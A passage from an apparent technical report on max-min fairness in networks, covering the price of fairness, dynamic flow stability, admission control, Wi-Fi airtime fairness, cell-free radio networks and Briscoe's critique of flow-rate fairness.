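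Bertsimas and colleagues thought this condition might be "too narrow to be relevant to practice". It does hold on a single shared link, where fair queueing operates, but it fails when one unit of a flow displaces two units of other traffic.

Even then, the loss may be far below the limit. Le Boudec's example with two links of capacity 10 meets both of the theorem's conditions. The limit for its 11 flows is 69%, but the actual loss is 5%, a total of 19 instead of 20, because only one flow crosses both links.

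### Can a fairer rule carry more traffic?

Max-min fairness can sometimes produce a larger total than a less strict fairness rule. The two can be compared within a family of rules called alpha-fairness, which has one parameter, alpha. Setting alpha to 0 gives the largest possible total, 1 gives proportional fairness, and infinity gives max-min fairness. It was natural to guess that raising alpha never increases throughput, because it had not done so in any example in the networking literature.

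*Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control* (Tang, Wang and Low, 2006) gave the first counter-example, and *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control* (Wang, 2005) explains it in detail. The network has five links in a row. Links 1 and 2 have a capacity of 10, and links 3, 4 and 5 have a capacity of 1,000. Each link has its own short flow. One longer flow crosses links 1 and 2, and another crosses links 2 to 5.

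The flow on links 1 and 2 crosses fewer links than the four-link flow, but both of its links are heavily congested, so proportional fairness gives it only about 2.5 units and gives the four-link flow about 3.7. Max-min fairness gives each of them 3.3. The four-link flow shrinks by about 0.4, which frees 0.4 on each of the three large links for the short flows to use. The short flows' gains there outweigh the losses on links 1 and 2.

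The total rises by only roughly 0.01%, from about 3,006.3 to 3,006.7, and the largest possible total is 3,020. Wang notes that the gain in this network could never exceed half the capacity of a small link, but did not know whether gains are always this small. So the example disproves a general law, but it gives an engineer little reason to expect more traffic from a fairer rule. It also shows that counting a flow's links is a poor way to judge how much it reduces the other flows' rates, because congestion on those links matters too.

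Wang also found that adding capacity can reduce the total. For example, four links might each have capacity 10 and carry their own short flow, while a fifth link has capacity 2. One long flow crosses links 1, 2 and 5, and another crosses links 3, 4 and 5. Under max-min fairness, the long flows get 1 each and the short flows get 9 each, for a total of 38. Doubling link 5's capacity to 4 gives the long flows 2 each and the short flows 8 each, which lowers the total to 36.

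In the earlier two-link example, an upgrade reduced one flow's share but raised the total. Here the upgrade lowers the total. The largest possible total is 40 both before and after the upgrade, so the price of fairness doubles from 5% to 10%. The smallest share also doubles, so the upgrade is a clear improvement by the standard of max-min fairness. Wang proves that the total always rises if the operator raises all capacities in the same proportion.

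### Typical losses

The worst-case bounds do not indicate how much a decision maker should expect to lose. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) studies this question using a random model with N people and a number of goods that cannot be split. Each person's value for each good is drawn independently from the same distribution.

Their answer is much more encouraging than the worst case. When the population grows and the number of goods per person stays fixed, the price of max-min fairness tends to zero if very high values are rare enough or if values have an upper limit. It also tends to zero when the population is fixed and the number of goods grows, if the values have finite variance.

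The case with one good per person shows why. In a large random problem, it is almost certainly possible to give everyone a good that meets some threshold of value to them once the chance that a given good meets it for a given person is slightly above (ln N)/N. With 1,000 people, this chance is about 0.7%, so even the worst-off person can expect a good from roughly the top 0.7% of the distribution. A decision maker who cares only about the total gives each good to whoever values it most, which typically means a value from around the top 0.1%. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these two levels are 0.993 and 0.999, so max-min fairness reduces the total by less than 1%.

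When a few values are unusually high, the gap closes much more slowly. For an exponential distribution, the first level is about 72% of the second with 1,000 people and about 81% with a million. These figures overstate the loss because they treat everyone as having no more than the worst-off person. Still, Glazner and Leshem say convergence can be "remarkably slow". The result for a growing population also doesn't cover distributions with a heavier tail, such as the lognormal.

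When there are few people and very many goods, giving each good to the person who values it most produces the largest total. It also gives everyone about the same amount, because chance differences average out over so many goods. This allocation is therefore already nearly max-min fair.

Both results depend on the people being alike. In the random model, nobody systematically takes more resources to serve than anyone else, while in the row of links the long flows always do. Glazner and Leshem leave open what happens when people differ or when their values depend on one another. Their result is therefore good evidence that fairness reduces total output only slightly among similar people with varied tastes, but weak evidence about a population in which some people need far more resources than others to reach the same level.

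### Is the total the right yardstick?

The price of fairness measures loss against the largest possible total, and the allocation that reaches this total can be hard to defend. In the row of links, the network carries 3 units only if two of the five flows get nothing. The 44.4% loss comes from serving these two flows.

Bertsimas and colleagues chose the sum because it often measures a system's efficiency, as throughput does for a network. They also report the objection that it isn't clearly ethical to greatly reduce some people's utility for the benefit of the whole. Cao and colleagues give the example of donated kidneys, where a policy that maximizes total years of healthy life gained can disadvantage groups of patients who would gain fewer years from a transplant.

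Delays cost US airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008, and researchers had proposed many flight schedules that would minimize the total cost. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, the vast majority were never implemented, ostensibly because they ignored how the delays were divided among airlines. If airlines won't accept the schedule with the smallest total cost, comparing a fair schedule with it exaggerates what fairness gives up. In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012), the same three researchers call the "right" objective a nebulous notion and treat efficiency and fairness as two separate issues in choosing one.

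The measured loss also depends on which quantity is added up. In the row of links, suppose a flow's value is the square root of its data rate, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. The fair allocation is still 1/3 each, and the five values add up to about 2.89. The largest possible sum is now about 3.32, when each short flow gets 9/11 and each long flow gets 1/11. The price of fairness drops from 44% to 13%, although the network and the fair allocation are the same. Bertsimas and colleagues' theorem covers both cases, since it applies to any utilities that meet its conditions.

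The price of fairness is calculated for a fixed list of users. Total output also changes if users come and go, because a network that finishes transfers slowly has more of them open at once.

The choice of units would matter at least as much for human power. Suppose Ann can attain 2 goals and Ben 1,024, which is 1 bit of power for Ann and 10 for Ben. A change that gives Ann 4 goals and leaves Ben with 512 keeps the total at 11 bits, but it reduces the total number of goals by almost half, from 1,026 to 516.

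## What happens when users keep arriving and leaving?

The price of fairness is defined for a fixed list of users, but on a real network transfers start at random moments and end when all the data has arrived. A transfer's rate therefore affects how many transfers will share the same links a minute later. *A Queueing Analysis of Max-Min Fairness, Proportional Fairness and Balanced Fairness* (Bonald, Massoulié and colleagues, 2006) compares three sharing rules with this feedback taken into account.

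### Flows that come and go

In the model, flows belong to classes, and all flows in a class need the same resources, such as links. Flows arrive at random, independently of one another, and bring random amounts of data. A class's load, the average amount of data it brings per second, is its arrival rate multiplied by its average flow size. Whenever a flow arrives or finishes, the network immediately recalculates every rate. The measure of performance is effective speed, the average size of a flow divided by the average time it takes to finish.

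Suppose a single link has a capacity of 100 units of data per second, and 8 flows arrive per second, each carrying 10 units on average. The load is 80 units per second. With equal sharing, the average number of flows in progress is the load divided by the spare capacity, 80/20 = 4. The effective speed of a flow equals the spare capacity, 20 units per second, so an average flow takes half a second. If the load rises to 95, there are 19 flows in progress on average and the speed drops to 5.

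A larger link serves everyone faster at the same relative load. With capacity 1,000 and load 800, there are still only 4 flows in progress on average, and each has an effective speed of 200. In the lecture notes *Dynamic resource sharing and balanced fairness*, Virtamo concludes that the exact sharing rule matters less when flows come and go than when the set of flows is fixed, because arrivals and departures largely determine performance.

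Equal sharing isn't the fastest rule, even on one link. *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic* (Massoulié and Roberts, 2000) calculates the effect of always serving the transfer with the least data left, on a link about two thirds full. Short transfers finish much sooner than under equal sharing. When sizes vary moderately, transfers more than five times the average size take slightly longer, but when sizes vary as widely as those of web files, transfers of every size finish sooner.

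Weights also have less effect than they seem to. Doubling a flow's weight speeds up a short transfer, but a very long transfer ends up with about the spare capacity whatever its weight, because it keeps using the capacity that smaller transfers leave free as they come and go.

### Which rules keep the number of users finite?

If the load lies outside the feasible set, no sharing rule can stop the number of flows from growing without limit. Bonald and colleagues prove that if the load lies strictly inside the set, the number of flows does not grow without limit under max-min fairness, proportional fairness or balanced fairness (described below). Their proof requires the feasible set to be convex and compact.

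Suppose a network using max-min fairness could carry 10% more traffic from every class at once than now arrives. If the class with the most flows relative to its load received 110% of that load, split equally among its flows, each flow would get a certain rate. The network can give that rate to every flow in the network, because the other classes have fewer flows relative to their loads and would use at most 110% of those loads. Max-min fairness makes the smallest rate as large as possible, so every flow gets at least that rate. The class with the most flows relative to its load therefore sends data faster than new data arrives, and it shrinks.

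This argument uses only the smallest share. *Network stability under max-min fair bandwidth sharing* (Bramson, 2010) proves stability for any rule that maximizes the smallest weighted share, however it divides the rest. Maximin is therefore enough to keep the number of flows finite, without the later steps of leximin.

Bramson's proof also covers much more general arrival patterns and flow sizes, but it requires a condition on sizes slightly stronger than finite variance. Any upper limit on file size would satisfy this condition. Massoulié and Roberts cite measurements of web traffic in which the largest files are so big that the fitted distribution has infinite variance, and Bramson reaches no conclusion about such cases.

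Always maximizing total throughput can let unfinished flows accumulate without limit, even when every link has enough capacity. Suppose two links can each carry 100 units per second. Each has a load of 50 from its own short flows, and long flows that need both links at once add 40, for a total of 90 per link. Giving short flows strict priority maximizes total throughput at every moment. But each link is free of short flows only half of the time, and both are free together only a quarter of the time, so the long flows can send at most 25 units per second on average. Their load is 40, so the number of unfinished long flows keeps growing. Under max-min fairness, the same traffic does not cause this growth.

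### Balanced fairness

The number of flows in progress under max-min fairness is hard to calculate because it depends on details such as how flow sizes vary. Bonald and colleagues prove that this dependence disappears only if the network amounts to a set of separate links. Thomas Bonald and Alexandre Proutière therefore introduced balanced fairness in 2002, a rule under which average performance depends only on the load of each class of flows.

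The rule must ensure that, for every pair of flows A and B, A's current rate times the rate B would get if A left equals B's current rate times the rate A would get if B left. Suppose one long flow crosses two links of capacity 1, and each link also carries one short flow. Max-min fairness gives all three ½. If the long flow left, each short flow would get 1. If one short flow left instead, the long flow would still get ½ because it would still share the other link. The two products are ½ × 1 = ½ and ½ × ½ = ¼, so max-min fairness doesn't meet the condition. Balanced fairness gives the long flow ⅓ and each short flow ⅔, which makes both products ⅓.

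Many rules satisfy the condition. Balanced fairness is the one that always sets rates at the edge of the feasible set. Engineers can calculate the probability of each combination of flows under this rule by starting with an empty network and adding one flow at a time. No network uses the rule in practice, but Bonald and colleagues recommend it for estimating how practical rules perform.

### Who ends up waiting?

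When phones keep arriving and leaving, the sharing rule affects which ones accumulate. For example, a base station might serve one phone at a time, sending 3 units per second to phones with good reception and only 1 to phones with bad reception. If the station maximizes total throughput, it serves bad-reception phones only when no others are present, so they stay longer and accumulate. Max-min fairness equalizes the rates by giving each bad-reception phone three times as much of the station's time as each good-reception phone. The good-reception phones, which could have finished quickly, then accumulate instead.

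In the table, both groups bring the same amount of data and the station is busy 80% of the time. The first row comes from the standard formula for a queue with strict priority, and the last two come from formulas in Bonald and colleagues.

| Rule | Speed, good reception | Speed, bad reception | Good-reception flows in progress | Bad-reception flows in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 2.4 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
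| Proportional fairness | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Max-min fairness | 0.3 | 0.225 | 2 | 2.67 |

Compared with proportional fairness, max-min fairness halves the speed of phones with good reception and raises that of the others by only an eighth. The gain is small because phones with bad reception mostly compete with one another. They need three times as long for the same data, so they account for three quarters of the station's busy time. Bonald and colleagues attribute the small gain to good-reception phones generating most of the load, but by their own formula the bad-reception phones generate most of it.

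If the good-reception phones account for three quarters of the busy time instead, the bad-reception phones benefit much more from max-min fairness. Their speed is 0.13 when the station maximizes the total, 0.2 under proportional fairness and 0.3 under max-min fairness. The good-reception phones' speed drops from 0.6 under proportional fairness to 0.45 under max-min fairness.

All of these rules keep the station busy, so they can change whose transfers make up the backlog but not the total amount of work waiting. A good-reception flow needs a third as much of the station's time as a bad-reception flow of the same size. If each good-reception flow is counted as a third of a flow, every row of the table adds up to 3⅓.

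Bonald and colleagues conclude that, once traffic is random, the "apparent trade-off between 'efficiency' and 'fairness' vanishes". This is true of throughput, because a stable network eventually carries everything that arrives. All stable rules therefore have the same long-run total, and fairness loses no output. But fairness and efficiency still conflict over delay. At the base station, max-min fairness has a third more flows in progress than the rule that maximizes the total (4.67 against 3.5), so the average transfer takes a third longer.

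### Wired networks

Massoulié and Roberts studied a row of links, with short flows that each use one link and long flows that cross all of them. With ten links of capacity 100 and one flow on each route, max-min fairness carries 550 units in total and proportional fairness about 918. But in simulations with random arrivals and equal loads on all routes, max-min fairness had fewer flows in progress than proportional fairness, so the average transfer finished sooner.

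This happens because proportional fairness slows the long flows so much that they accumulate. If the long flows and each link's short flows all have a load of 40, their formula gives an average of 14 long flows in progress, each with an effective speed of about 2.9, and 2 short flows per link with a speed of 20, for a total of 34 flows. Giving the long flows absolute priority is no better. The total is again exactly 34, because the short flows accumulate instead. Massoulié and Roberts had no evidence that max-min fairness is the better choice on networks in general.

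In most other wired examples, the choice of rule makes little difference to speeds. Bonald and colleagues simulated a tree in which a main link of capacity 2 feeds three branches of capacity 1, and the three rules gave indistinguishable speeds. In a second tree, one class used only the main link of capacity 2 and another also crossed a link of capacity 1. With the main link 80% full, balanced fairness gave the first class a speed of 0.4 and the second 0.15, and the other two rules came very close to this. Timonen (2003), in *Simulation Studies on Performance of Balanced Fairness*, also found comparatively small differences on lines, grids and trees. Max-min fairness generally gave long routes more speed than balanced fairness did and short routes less.

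In Bonald and colleagues' wireless examples, max-min fairness was often much worse than the other two rules. They blame its absolute priority for flows with low rates, which lets phones with bad reception take most of the station's time. In one example, though, two neighbouring base stations coordinated to avoid interference, and all three rules performed about equally well. All of these networks are very small, and Bonald and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary until someone tests more realistic networks.

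### When demand exceeds capacity

The stability results hold only while the load is below capacity. If the load on the link of capacity 100 rises to 120, 12 flows arrive each second and the link can finish only 10. After a minute, about 120 flows are in progress and each gets less than 1 unit per second. After an hour, there are about 7,200, and each gets about 0.014. Max-min fairness still makes the smallest share as large as possible at every moment, but the shares keep shrinking because it divides capacity among all the flows present and turns none away.

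In practice, people give up long before then. Massoulié and Roberts point out that a link can be fully busy while completing very few transfers, because it uses its capacity on transfers that users later abandon.

Glazner and Leshem's encouraging result for large populations does not help here. In their model, nobody arrives or leaves, and a larger population comes with a larger supply of goods, whereas an overloaded link gains users without gaining capacity.

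Massoulié and Roberts therefore recommend admission control, which means refusing new flows when too many are already in progress. If a transfer is worthless below some minimum speed, slowing everyone down can be worse than rejecting someone. They were arguing against a common view that slowing everyone down is always better because each extra user gains something. Their proposal is simple to run, since a router only has to keep a list of active flows, reject packets from new flows when the list is full, and remove flows that have stopped sending packets.

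A cap on the number of flows rarely affects anyone at normal loads. With a limit of 50 flows and a load of 80, the link rejects about 3 flows in a million. With a load of 120, it rejects one in six, but it could not have carried that part of the demand anyway. Every admitted flow gets at least 2 units per second.

Operators of language-model servers now face the same problem. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) describes llm-d, a system for running models across many servers, which holds requests in a central queue and applies fairness and priority policies before passing them on. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) takes a turn-taking scheduler and adds a controller that postpones or rejects requests when the system is overloaded. Raising or lowering the controller's thresholds by 20% changed how much useful work the system did but did not make it collapse.

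Admission control conflicts with leximin if the operator counts rates, but can be compatible with it if the operator counts useful transfers. Suppose 60 flows request the link and the operator admits 50. The other ten get nothing, while equal sharing would give all 60 about 1.7 units per second, so leximin applied to rates picks equal sharing. But if a transfer needs at least 2 units per second to be useful, equal sharing gives none of the 60 a useful transfer, and leximin applied to useful transfers favours admitting 50.

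The operator then has to decide whom to refuse. *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* (2026) builds a limit on unfairness into the admission rule, measuring unfairness as the volume of unfulfilled requests divided by total demand over a chosen period. A long period allows short spells in which many users get nothing, which the system would have to correct quickly if the period were short.

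## What happens when one user is very costly to serve?

In the base-station example, phones with bad reception needed three times as much of the station's time as the others to receive the same amount of data. On real radio channels, the difference can be tenfold or more. How max-min fairness affects the other users depends on whether capacity taken from a fast user can always help a slow one.

On wired networks, slowing a faster flow often cannot help the slower ones. In the earlier example with links of capacity 10 and 4, flow a ended at 8 and flows b and c at 2 each. Cutting a's rate would free capacity only on the larger link, but b and c are limited by the smaller one.

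Radio stations on one channel share the same airtime, so airtime that one station gives up can go to another. Radunović and Le Boudec call this the solidarity property in *Rate Performance Objectives of Multihop Wireless Networks* (2004). A feasible set of rate allocations has this property if a small cut in any user's rate makes it possible to raise any other user's rate slightly without lowering anyone else's.

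### Why everyone gets the same rate

On any feasible set with this property, a max-min fair allocation gives all users the same rate. If it gave Ann a higher rate than Ben, we could raise Ben's rate slightly by lowering Ann's, with Ann still ahead and nobody else worse off, so the allocation would not be max-min fair.

Progressive filling therefore raises all the shares together and freezes them at the same moment. Nothing is left to allocate in the later steps of leximin, which let flow a reach 8 on the wired network.

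Radunović and Le Boudec prove that a broad class of multi-hop wireless networks, in which devices can relay one another's data, has the property. Their model assumes that a link's rate rises with the strength of its signal relative to noise and interference, that every device receives at least a faint signal from every other, and that an ideal controller decides which devices send, when, and at what power. The data may take any route.

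To see how the proof works, suppose link L carries Ann's data and link K is holding Ben back. The controller takes a period in which L is sending and splits it into three parts:

1. In the first part, nothing changes.
2. In the second, L goes silent, so the other active links suffer less interference and carry slightly more.
3. In the third, L stays silent and K sends, at a transmission power low enough to disturb the other active links less than L did.

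Links that share a device with K must stop during the third part, because a device can use only one link at a time. If that part is short enough, the extra data they carried in the second part makes up for the pause. Ann loses a little, Ben gains a little, and nobody else loses.

The result fails if the network consists of groups of devices that cannot hear one another, since the others gain nothing when one group stops transmitting. It can also fail if batteries limit a device's average transmission power, because a device that has used up its energy cannot use the time others give up.

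### What equal rates cost in a wireless network

Radunović and Le Boudec illustrate the problem in a short companion paper, *Why Max-min Fairness Is Not Suitable For Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*. Eight devices stand in a ring, and each sends data to its neighbour. A ninth flow connects a device at the ring's centre to one some distance away. Max-min fairness gives all nine flows the same rate. As the distant device moves further off, that rate falls towards zero. Under proportional fairness, the flows on the ring keep rates of the same order of magnitude, and only the distant flow's rate falls towards zero.

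Radunović and Le Boudec also simulated less regular networks, with 12 devices placed at random on a square of 100 by 100 metres and paired into six flows. At high transmission power, these networks carried up to ten times as much data under proportional fairness as under max-min fairness. Maximizing the total was no better, since in one typical layout it gave everything to the shortest flow and nothing to the other five. They therefore recommended proportional fairness for such networks. The choice of rule made almost no difference when battery limits were tight, but max-min fairness was still inefficient when the limit on average transmission power was at least half of the maximum.

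The tenfold figure comes from very small networks with an ideal controller, because the calculation grows too fast to run on larger ones. But the equality result applies at any size, so a single badly placed device can hold back any network that fits the model.

### Ten stations on one channel

Suppose ten stations share a channel with no overheads, and all of them always have data to send. Nine can each send at 11 megabits per second (Mb/s) when they have the channel to themselves, and the tenth, which is far away, can send at only 1 Mb/s.

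If every station gets the same rate r, each fast station needs a fraction r/11 of the time and the slow station needs a fraction r. These fractions must add up to 1, so 9r/11 + r = 1 and r = 0.55. If each station instead gets a tenth of the time, it sends at a tenth of its top speed.

| | Each fast station | Slow station | Total | Slow station's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates (max-min) | 0.55 Mb/s | 0.55 Mb/s | 5.5 Mb/s | 55% |
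| Equal time | 1.1 Mb/s | 0.1 Mb/s | 10 Mb/s | 10% |
| Slow station absent | 1.22 Mb/s | none | 11 Mb/s | 0% |

Under equal rates, adding the slow station cuts every other station's rate by more than half. Under equal time, it cuts their rates by a tenth, the same as adding another fast station. If the slow station moves further away and its maximum rate drops to 0.1 Mb/s, equal rates give every station about 0.09 Mb/s, and the slow station takes 92% of the time. Equal time still gives each fast station 1.1 Mb/s.

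The problem arises only if the slow station wants a lot of data. If it wants just 0.1 Mb/s, max-min fairness gives it a tenth of the time and divides the rest among the other nine stations, which get 1.1 Mb/s each, the same allocation as under equal time.

### The Wi-Fi anomaly

Wi-Fi networks behaved much as in the first row of the table, although nobody had set out to apply max-min fairness to data rates. *Performance anomaly of 802.11b* (Heusse, Rousseau and colleagues, 2003) studied an early Wi-Fi standard with a top speed of 11 Mb/s. A device whose transmissions repeatedly fail, for instance because it is far from the access point, drops to 5.5, 2 or 1 Mb/s. Before sending, every device waits for the channel to be free and then for a random interval, which gives all devices the same long-run chance to send the next packet. If packets are the same size, all devices send the same amount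 of data, but a device at 1 Mb/s occupies the channel about eleven times as long per packet as one at 11 Mb/s.

Heusse and colleagues measured this with laptops. Two laptops at full speed got 3.1 and 3.4 Mb/s. When they forced one to transmit at 1 Mb/s, each got 0.76 Mb/s. With four laptops, slowing one reduced the total from 6.3 to 2.3 Mb/s.

They noted that real conditions can reduce the effect. A device with bad reception also loses packets, and TCP, the most common transfer method on the internet, responds to losses by sending less. In a test with one moving laptop and one stationary laptop, the stationary one sped up when the moving one's reception became very poor.

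Radunović and Le Boudec proved that Wi-Fi of this kind implements max-min fairness when all devices talk to one access point. They argued that any protocol pursuing max-min fairness under the conditions of their model would cause the same slowdown.

Slow devices are common even in small spaces. Tan and Guttag (2004), in *Time-based Fairness Improves Performance in Multi-rate WLANs*, recorded Wi-Fi traffic at a student workshop in a room of about 12 by 8 metres. In one session, more than 30% of the data travelled below the top speed.

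### Sharing airtime equally

Tan and Guttag proposed giving each device the same amount of channel time instead of the same amount of data. Their access point keeps an account for each device, tops it up at a steady rate, and deducts the channel time used by each packet to or from the device, including failed attempts. It holds back packets for devices that have overdrawn their accounts. If some devices don't use all their time, the others get it under the max-min rule, which now applies to time instead of data.

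On a channel where stations take turns, proportional fairness also gives each station equal time. Each station's rate is its top speed multiplied by its share of time. The top speeds are fixed, so the product of the rates is largest when the shares of time are equal. Equal time also gives each user the same fraction of their own maximum. Bertsimas and colleagues used this version of max-min fairness for users with different maximums.

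Tan and Guttag used speeds they had measured on real devices to calculate the throughput of four stations running at 1, 2, 11 and 11 Mb/s. Equal rates give each station 0.44 Mb/s, for a total of 1.74 Mb/s. Equal time gives them 0.20, 0.37, 1.30 and 1.30 Mb/s, for a total of 3.18 Mb/s, which is 82% more. They argued for equal time because it improves the network's overall performance. They did not claim that it is fairer, writing that "Fairness is, of course, a subjective notion".

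Many other remedies followed, but none came into wide use until engineers changed Linux, the operating system that runs on many home routers. In *Ending the Anomaly*, Høiland-Jørgensen, Kazior and colleagues (2017) adapted a form of fair queueing to count airtime instead of bytes. They tested it with two fast stations near the access point and a slow one limited to 7.2 Mb/s. Under the old software, the slow station took about 80% of the airtime and got 5.3 Mb/s, while the fast stations got 7.1 and 6.3. Under the new software, each station had a third of the airtime. The slow station's speed fell to 2.0 Mb/s, the fast stations' speeds rose to 38.8 and 35.6, and the total rose from 18.7 to 76.4.

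Equal airtime accounts for only part of this fourfold gain. Høiland-Jørgensen and colleagues also reorganized the router's queues, which let fast stations send more packets in each transmission. In a test that mixed a voice call with large downloads, total throughput was 28.3 Mb/s with the old software, 43.8 with the new queues alone, and 57.0 with the new queues and equal airtime.

An independent group repeated some of the tests with 30 devices, one of them limited to 1 Mb/s. That device took about two thirds of the airtime while competing with 28 others. Giving devices equal airtime raised total throughput from 3.3 to 17.7 Mb/s.

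The Linux project accepted the changes, which made them available to billions of devices, although the airtime scheduler at first worked with only one family of Wi-Fi chips. Fietkau (2022), in *mac80211*, a set of changes to Linux's Wi-Fi code, went back to the earlier way of scheduling airtime because a newer one starved some queues and caused long delays. Fietkau made the same change in OpenWrt, an open-source system for routers. Some manufacturers also offer airtime fairness. Keenetic, a router maker, says on its help page *Airtime Fairness* that the feature is available for both of the main Wi-Fi frequency bands on some models and is on by default for the 5 GHz band.

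### What equal airtime leaves the slow user

Slow devices can lose much of their bandwidth, although Keenetic tells customers to expect "a slight decrease in bandwidth only on slow devices". The slow station's rate fell by 62% in Høiland-Jørgensen and colleagues' test with three stations, and it falls by 82% in the example with ten. In the test with 30 devices, the slow device's typical delay rose about tenfold, though the average delay across all devices halved. The review site Dong Knows warns that the feature can slow a home's cheap smart devices "to a crawl".

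Under equal time, slow users still have a guarantee, which Tan and Guttag call the baseline property. Each station gets the rate it would have if all its competitors ran at its own speed. In the example, the slow station gets 0.1 Mb/s, the same as each of ten slow stations would get, so the others' speed neither hurts nor helps it. Under equal rates, it gets 0.55 Mb/s only because the other nine need so little time.

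A slow user may also lose less than the rates suggest if transfers are finite. Suppose a station at 1 Mb/s and another at 11 Mb/s each have 11 megabits to send. Under equal rates, both finish after 12 seconds. Under equal time, the fast station finishes after 2 seconds. The slow one then has the channel to itself and still finishes after 12. Tan and Guttag use this argument to show that equal time shortens the average transfer without delaying the last one. The argument fails when new fast stations keep arriving, but even then the slow user's loss can be small, as it was for the phones with bad reception at the base station under proportional fairness.

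The finishing time does not help someone on a video call, who needs a minimum rate now. Users also don't usually choose to be slow. Tan and Guttag placed four receivers about 1 to 9 metres from an access point, some of them behind walls, and more than half of the data went out at the lowest speed. With equal airtime, the walls slow only the users behind them, while with equal rates they slow everyone on the channel. If the purpose of the network is to give everybody a usable connection, sharing the slowdown may be worth a lower total throughput.

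### Where engineers still choose max-min

Max-min fairness is still a common objective in research on cell-free radio networks, a proposed design for future mobile networks. Many small access points spread over an area cooperate to serve each phone, so there are no cells with badly served edges. The controller decides how much transmission power each access point devotes to each phone. *Spectrum Coexistence, Network Dimensioning, and Cell-Free Architectures in 5G and 5G-Advanced* (2026) describes max-min fairness as one of two standard objectives, often used as a benchmark for "uniform service". It notes that the other, maximizing the total across users, may disadvantage users at the edge.

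In *Unsupervised Learning for Scalable Downlink Power Control in Cell-Free Massive MIMO* (2026), Di Gennaro, Buonanno and colleagues chose max-min because "the weakest UE determines the perceived service quality" (UE, or user equipment, means a device such as a phone). The exact solution needs information from the whole network and repeated optimization, and the computation in each round grows with the cube of the number of users. They trained a neural network to choose transmission powers directly, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of users. In simulations with eight users and 16 access points, this method nearly doubled the worst-served user's data rate for a given amount of radio spectrum, compared with existing methods that scale to large networks.

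Khan, Ammar and Adve (2026), in *Unifying Performance and Equity via Percentile Optimization and Cell-Free Massive MIMO*, consider max-min fairness "fragile" even in networks, because a user with a very poor connection takes a disproportionate share of the resources. They also cite a proof that the max-min rate almost certainly tends to zero as the number of users grows without bound. They prefer to maximize the total rate of the worst-served users, such as the lowest 10%. In simulations, this raised that group's average rate by 56 to 72% compared with a standard method. That method was not max-min fairness, so the result doesn't measure the gain over max-min fairness.

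Cell-free networks probably suit max-min fairness better than ordinary ones because they make the worst-placed users easier to serve. Khan and colleagues cite a hundredfold improvement in the ratio of signal to interference and noise for users near the bottom of the range, compared with the large antenna arrays in today's networks. If every user gets the same rate, such an improvement helps everybody. For example, if a new access point lets the slow station in the ten-station example send at 5.5 Mb/s instead of 1, the common rate rises from 0.55 to 1 Mb/s. If stations get equal time instead, only the slow station gains, from 0.1 to 0.55 Mb/s.

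## Who counts as a user, and can the rule be exploited?

Equal airtime stops one slow device from holding back everyone else on a Wi-Fi channel, but it still gives each device an equal share, so a person with three busy devices gets three shares. Any version of max-min fairness depends on who or what counts as a user. In computer networks the users are usually flows, and anyone can easily create more of them.

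### Opening more flows

Suppose ten people share a link of capacity 10. If each opens one flow, each gets 1. If nine people open one flow each and the tenth opens eleven, the link carries 20 flows at 0.5 each, so the tenth person gets 5.5 and the others get 0.5. This allocation is max-min fair among flows but very unequal among people. The nine can catch up only by opening more flows. If everybody opens eleven, each person is back to 1, and the link carries 110 flows instead of ten.

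Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, argued that engineers should stop treating equal flow rates as fair, because they share the wrong thing (data rate) among the wrong entities (flows). People, companies and institutions can have a claim to fair treatment, but a flow is only a transfer between two programs. Briscoe compared calling equal flow rates fair to calling food rations fair because the boxes are the same size, without asking how many boxes each person gets.

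The paper describes two loopholes "the size of barn doors". Users can gain by opening more flows than anyone else and by keeping them running longer. File-sharing programs were already doing both, and some internet providers had responded by capping customers' data or slowing particular applications.

Limiting the number of flows between any two computers does not close the first loophole. In one of Briscoe's examples, three pairs of computers communicate over the same link, and the three senders pass on parts of one another's data, so their three flows look like nine. If a fourth pair sends its data directly, it has one flow out of ten and gets a tenth of the link, while each cooperating pair gets three tenths. If the three pairs had not cooperated, each of the four pairs would have had a quarter.

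Routers can't reliably tell which flows belong to the same person, because hundreds of people may share one internet address and one person may use several. Nagle's original scheme gave a queue to each sending computer. Demers and colleagues preferred a queue for each pair of sender and receiver, since some computers have a claim to more capacity than others. They accepted that a sender could then gain capacity by faking transfers to many destinations. Any rule that favours whoever has least must define who counts, and that includes a rule for an AI system that tries to raise human power.

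### Equal shares now and equal shares over time

The second loophole exists because routers share capacity at each instant and keep no record of who received what before. Briscoe gives the example of a refugee camp during a famine, where loaves of bread arrive regularly and the people queueing for each loaf divide it equally. One person joins every queue, and everyone else joins only one. If ten people share each of 100 loaves, this person ends up with ten loaves and everybody else with a tenth of one. Whether that is fair depends on whether this person is needy or greedy, which nobody can tell from a single queue.

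Briscoe argues that the network should be able to support fairness policies that depend on history, because realistic policies probably will, though he doesn't insist that they must. Routers are a poor place to keep the records, because a flow from almost anyone in the world may cross almost any router. Keeping records about flows would not help either, since a user who had already received a lot could start a new flow with a clean record.

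### Holding people to account for congestion

Briscoe also argued that data rate is a bad measure of both the benefit to a user and the burden on others. The benefit per unit of data may differ by ten orders of magnitude between a text message and a video. The burden depends on how congested the path is, and sending data over a link with spare capacity takes nothing from other users.

Briscoe's alternative, cost fairness, holds people responsible for their congestion volume, which is their data rate multiplied by the level of congestion, added up over time. Suppose two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second (kb/s) for half a second into a line that can carry 450. Together they send 500 kb/s, so 50 kb/s, or 10%, cannot get through. The first user causes 200 × 10% × 0.5 = 10 kilobits of congestion, and the second causes 300 × 10% × 0.5 = 15. The sum, 25 kilobits, is the amount of data the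 line drops.

Neither loophole works under this measure. If the second user splits the 300 kb/s into three flows of 100 kb/s, each flow causes 5 kilobits and the total is still 15 kilobits. Sending for twice as long under the same conditions doubles the user's congestion volume.

Briscoe stressed that cost fairness does not require charging people for congestion. An internet provider could keep its flat monthly fee and limit how much congestion each customer may cause in a month. The provider has to enforce the limit where the sender connects to the network, but information about congestion normally emerges at the other end of the path. Briscoe and colleagues had therefore proposed a protocol called re-ECN, in which senders attach credit to their packets and congestion along the way uses it up. The network delivers the data only if the credit lasts.

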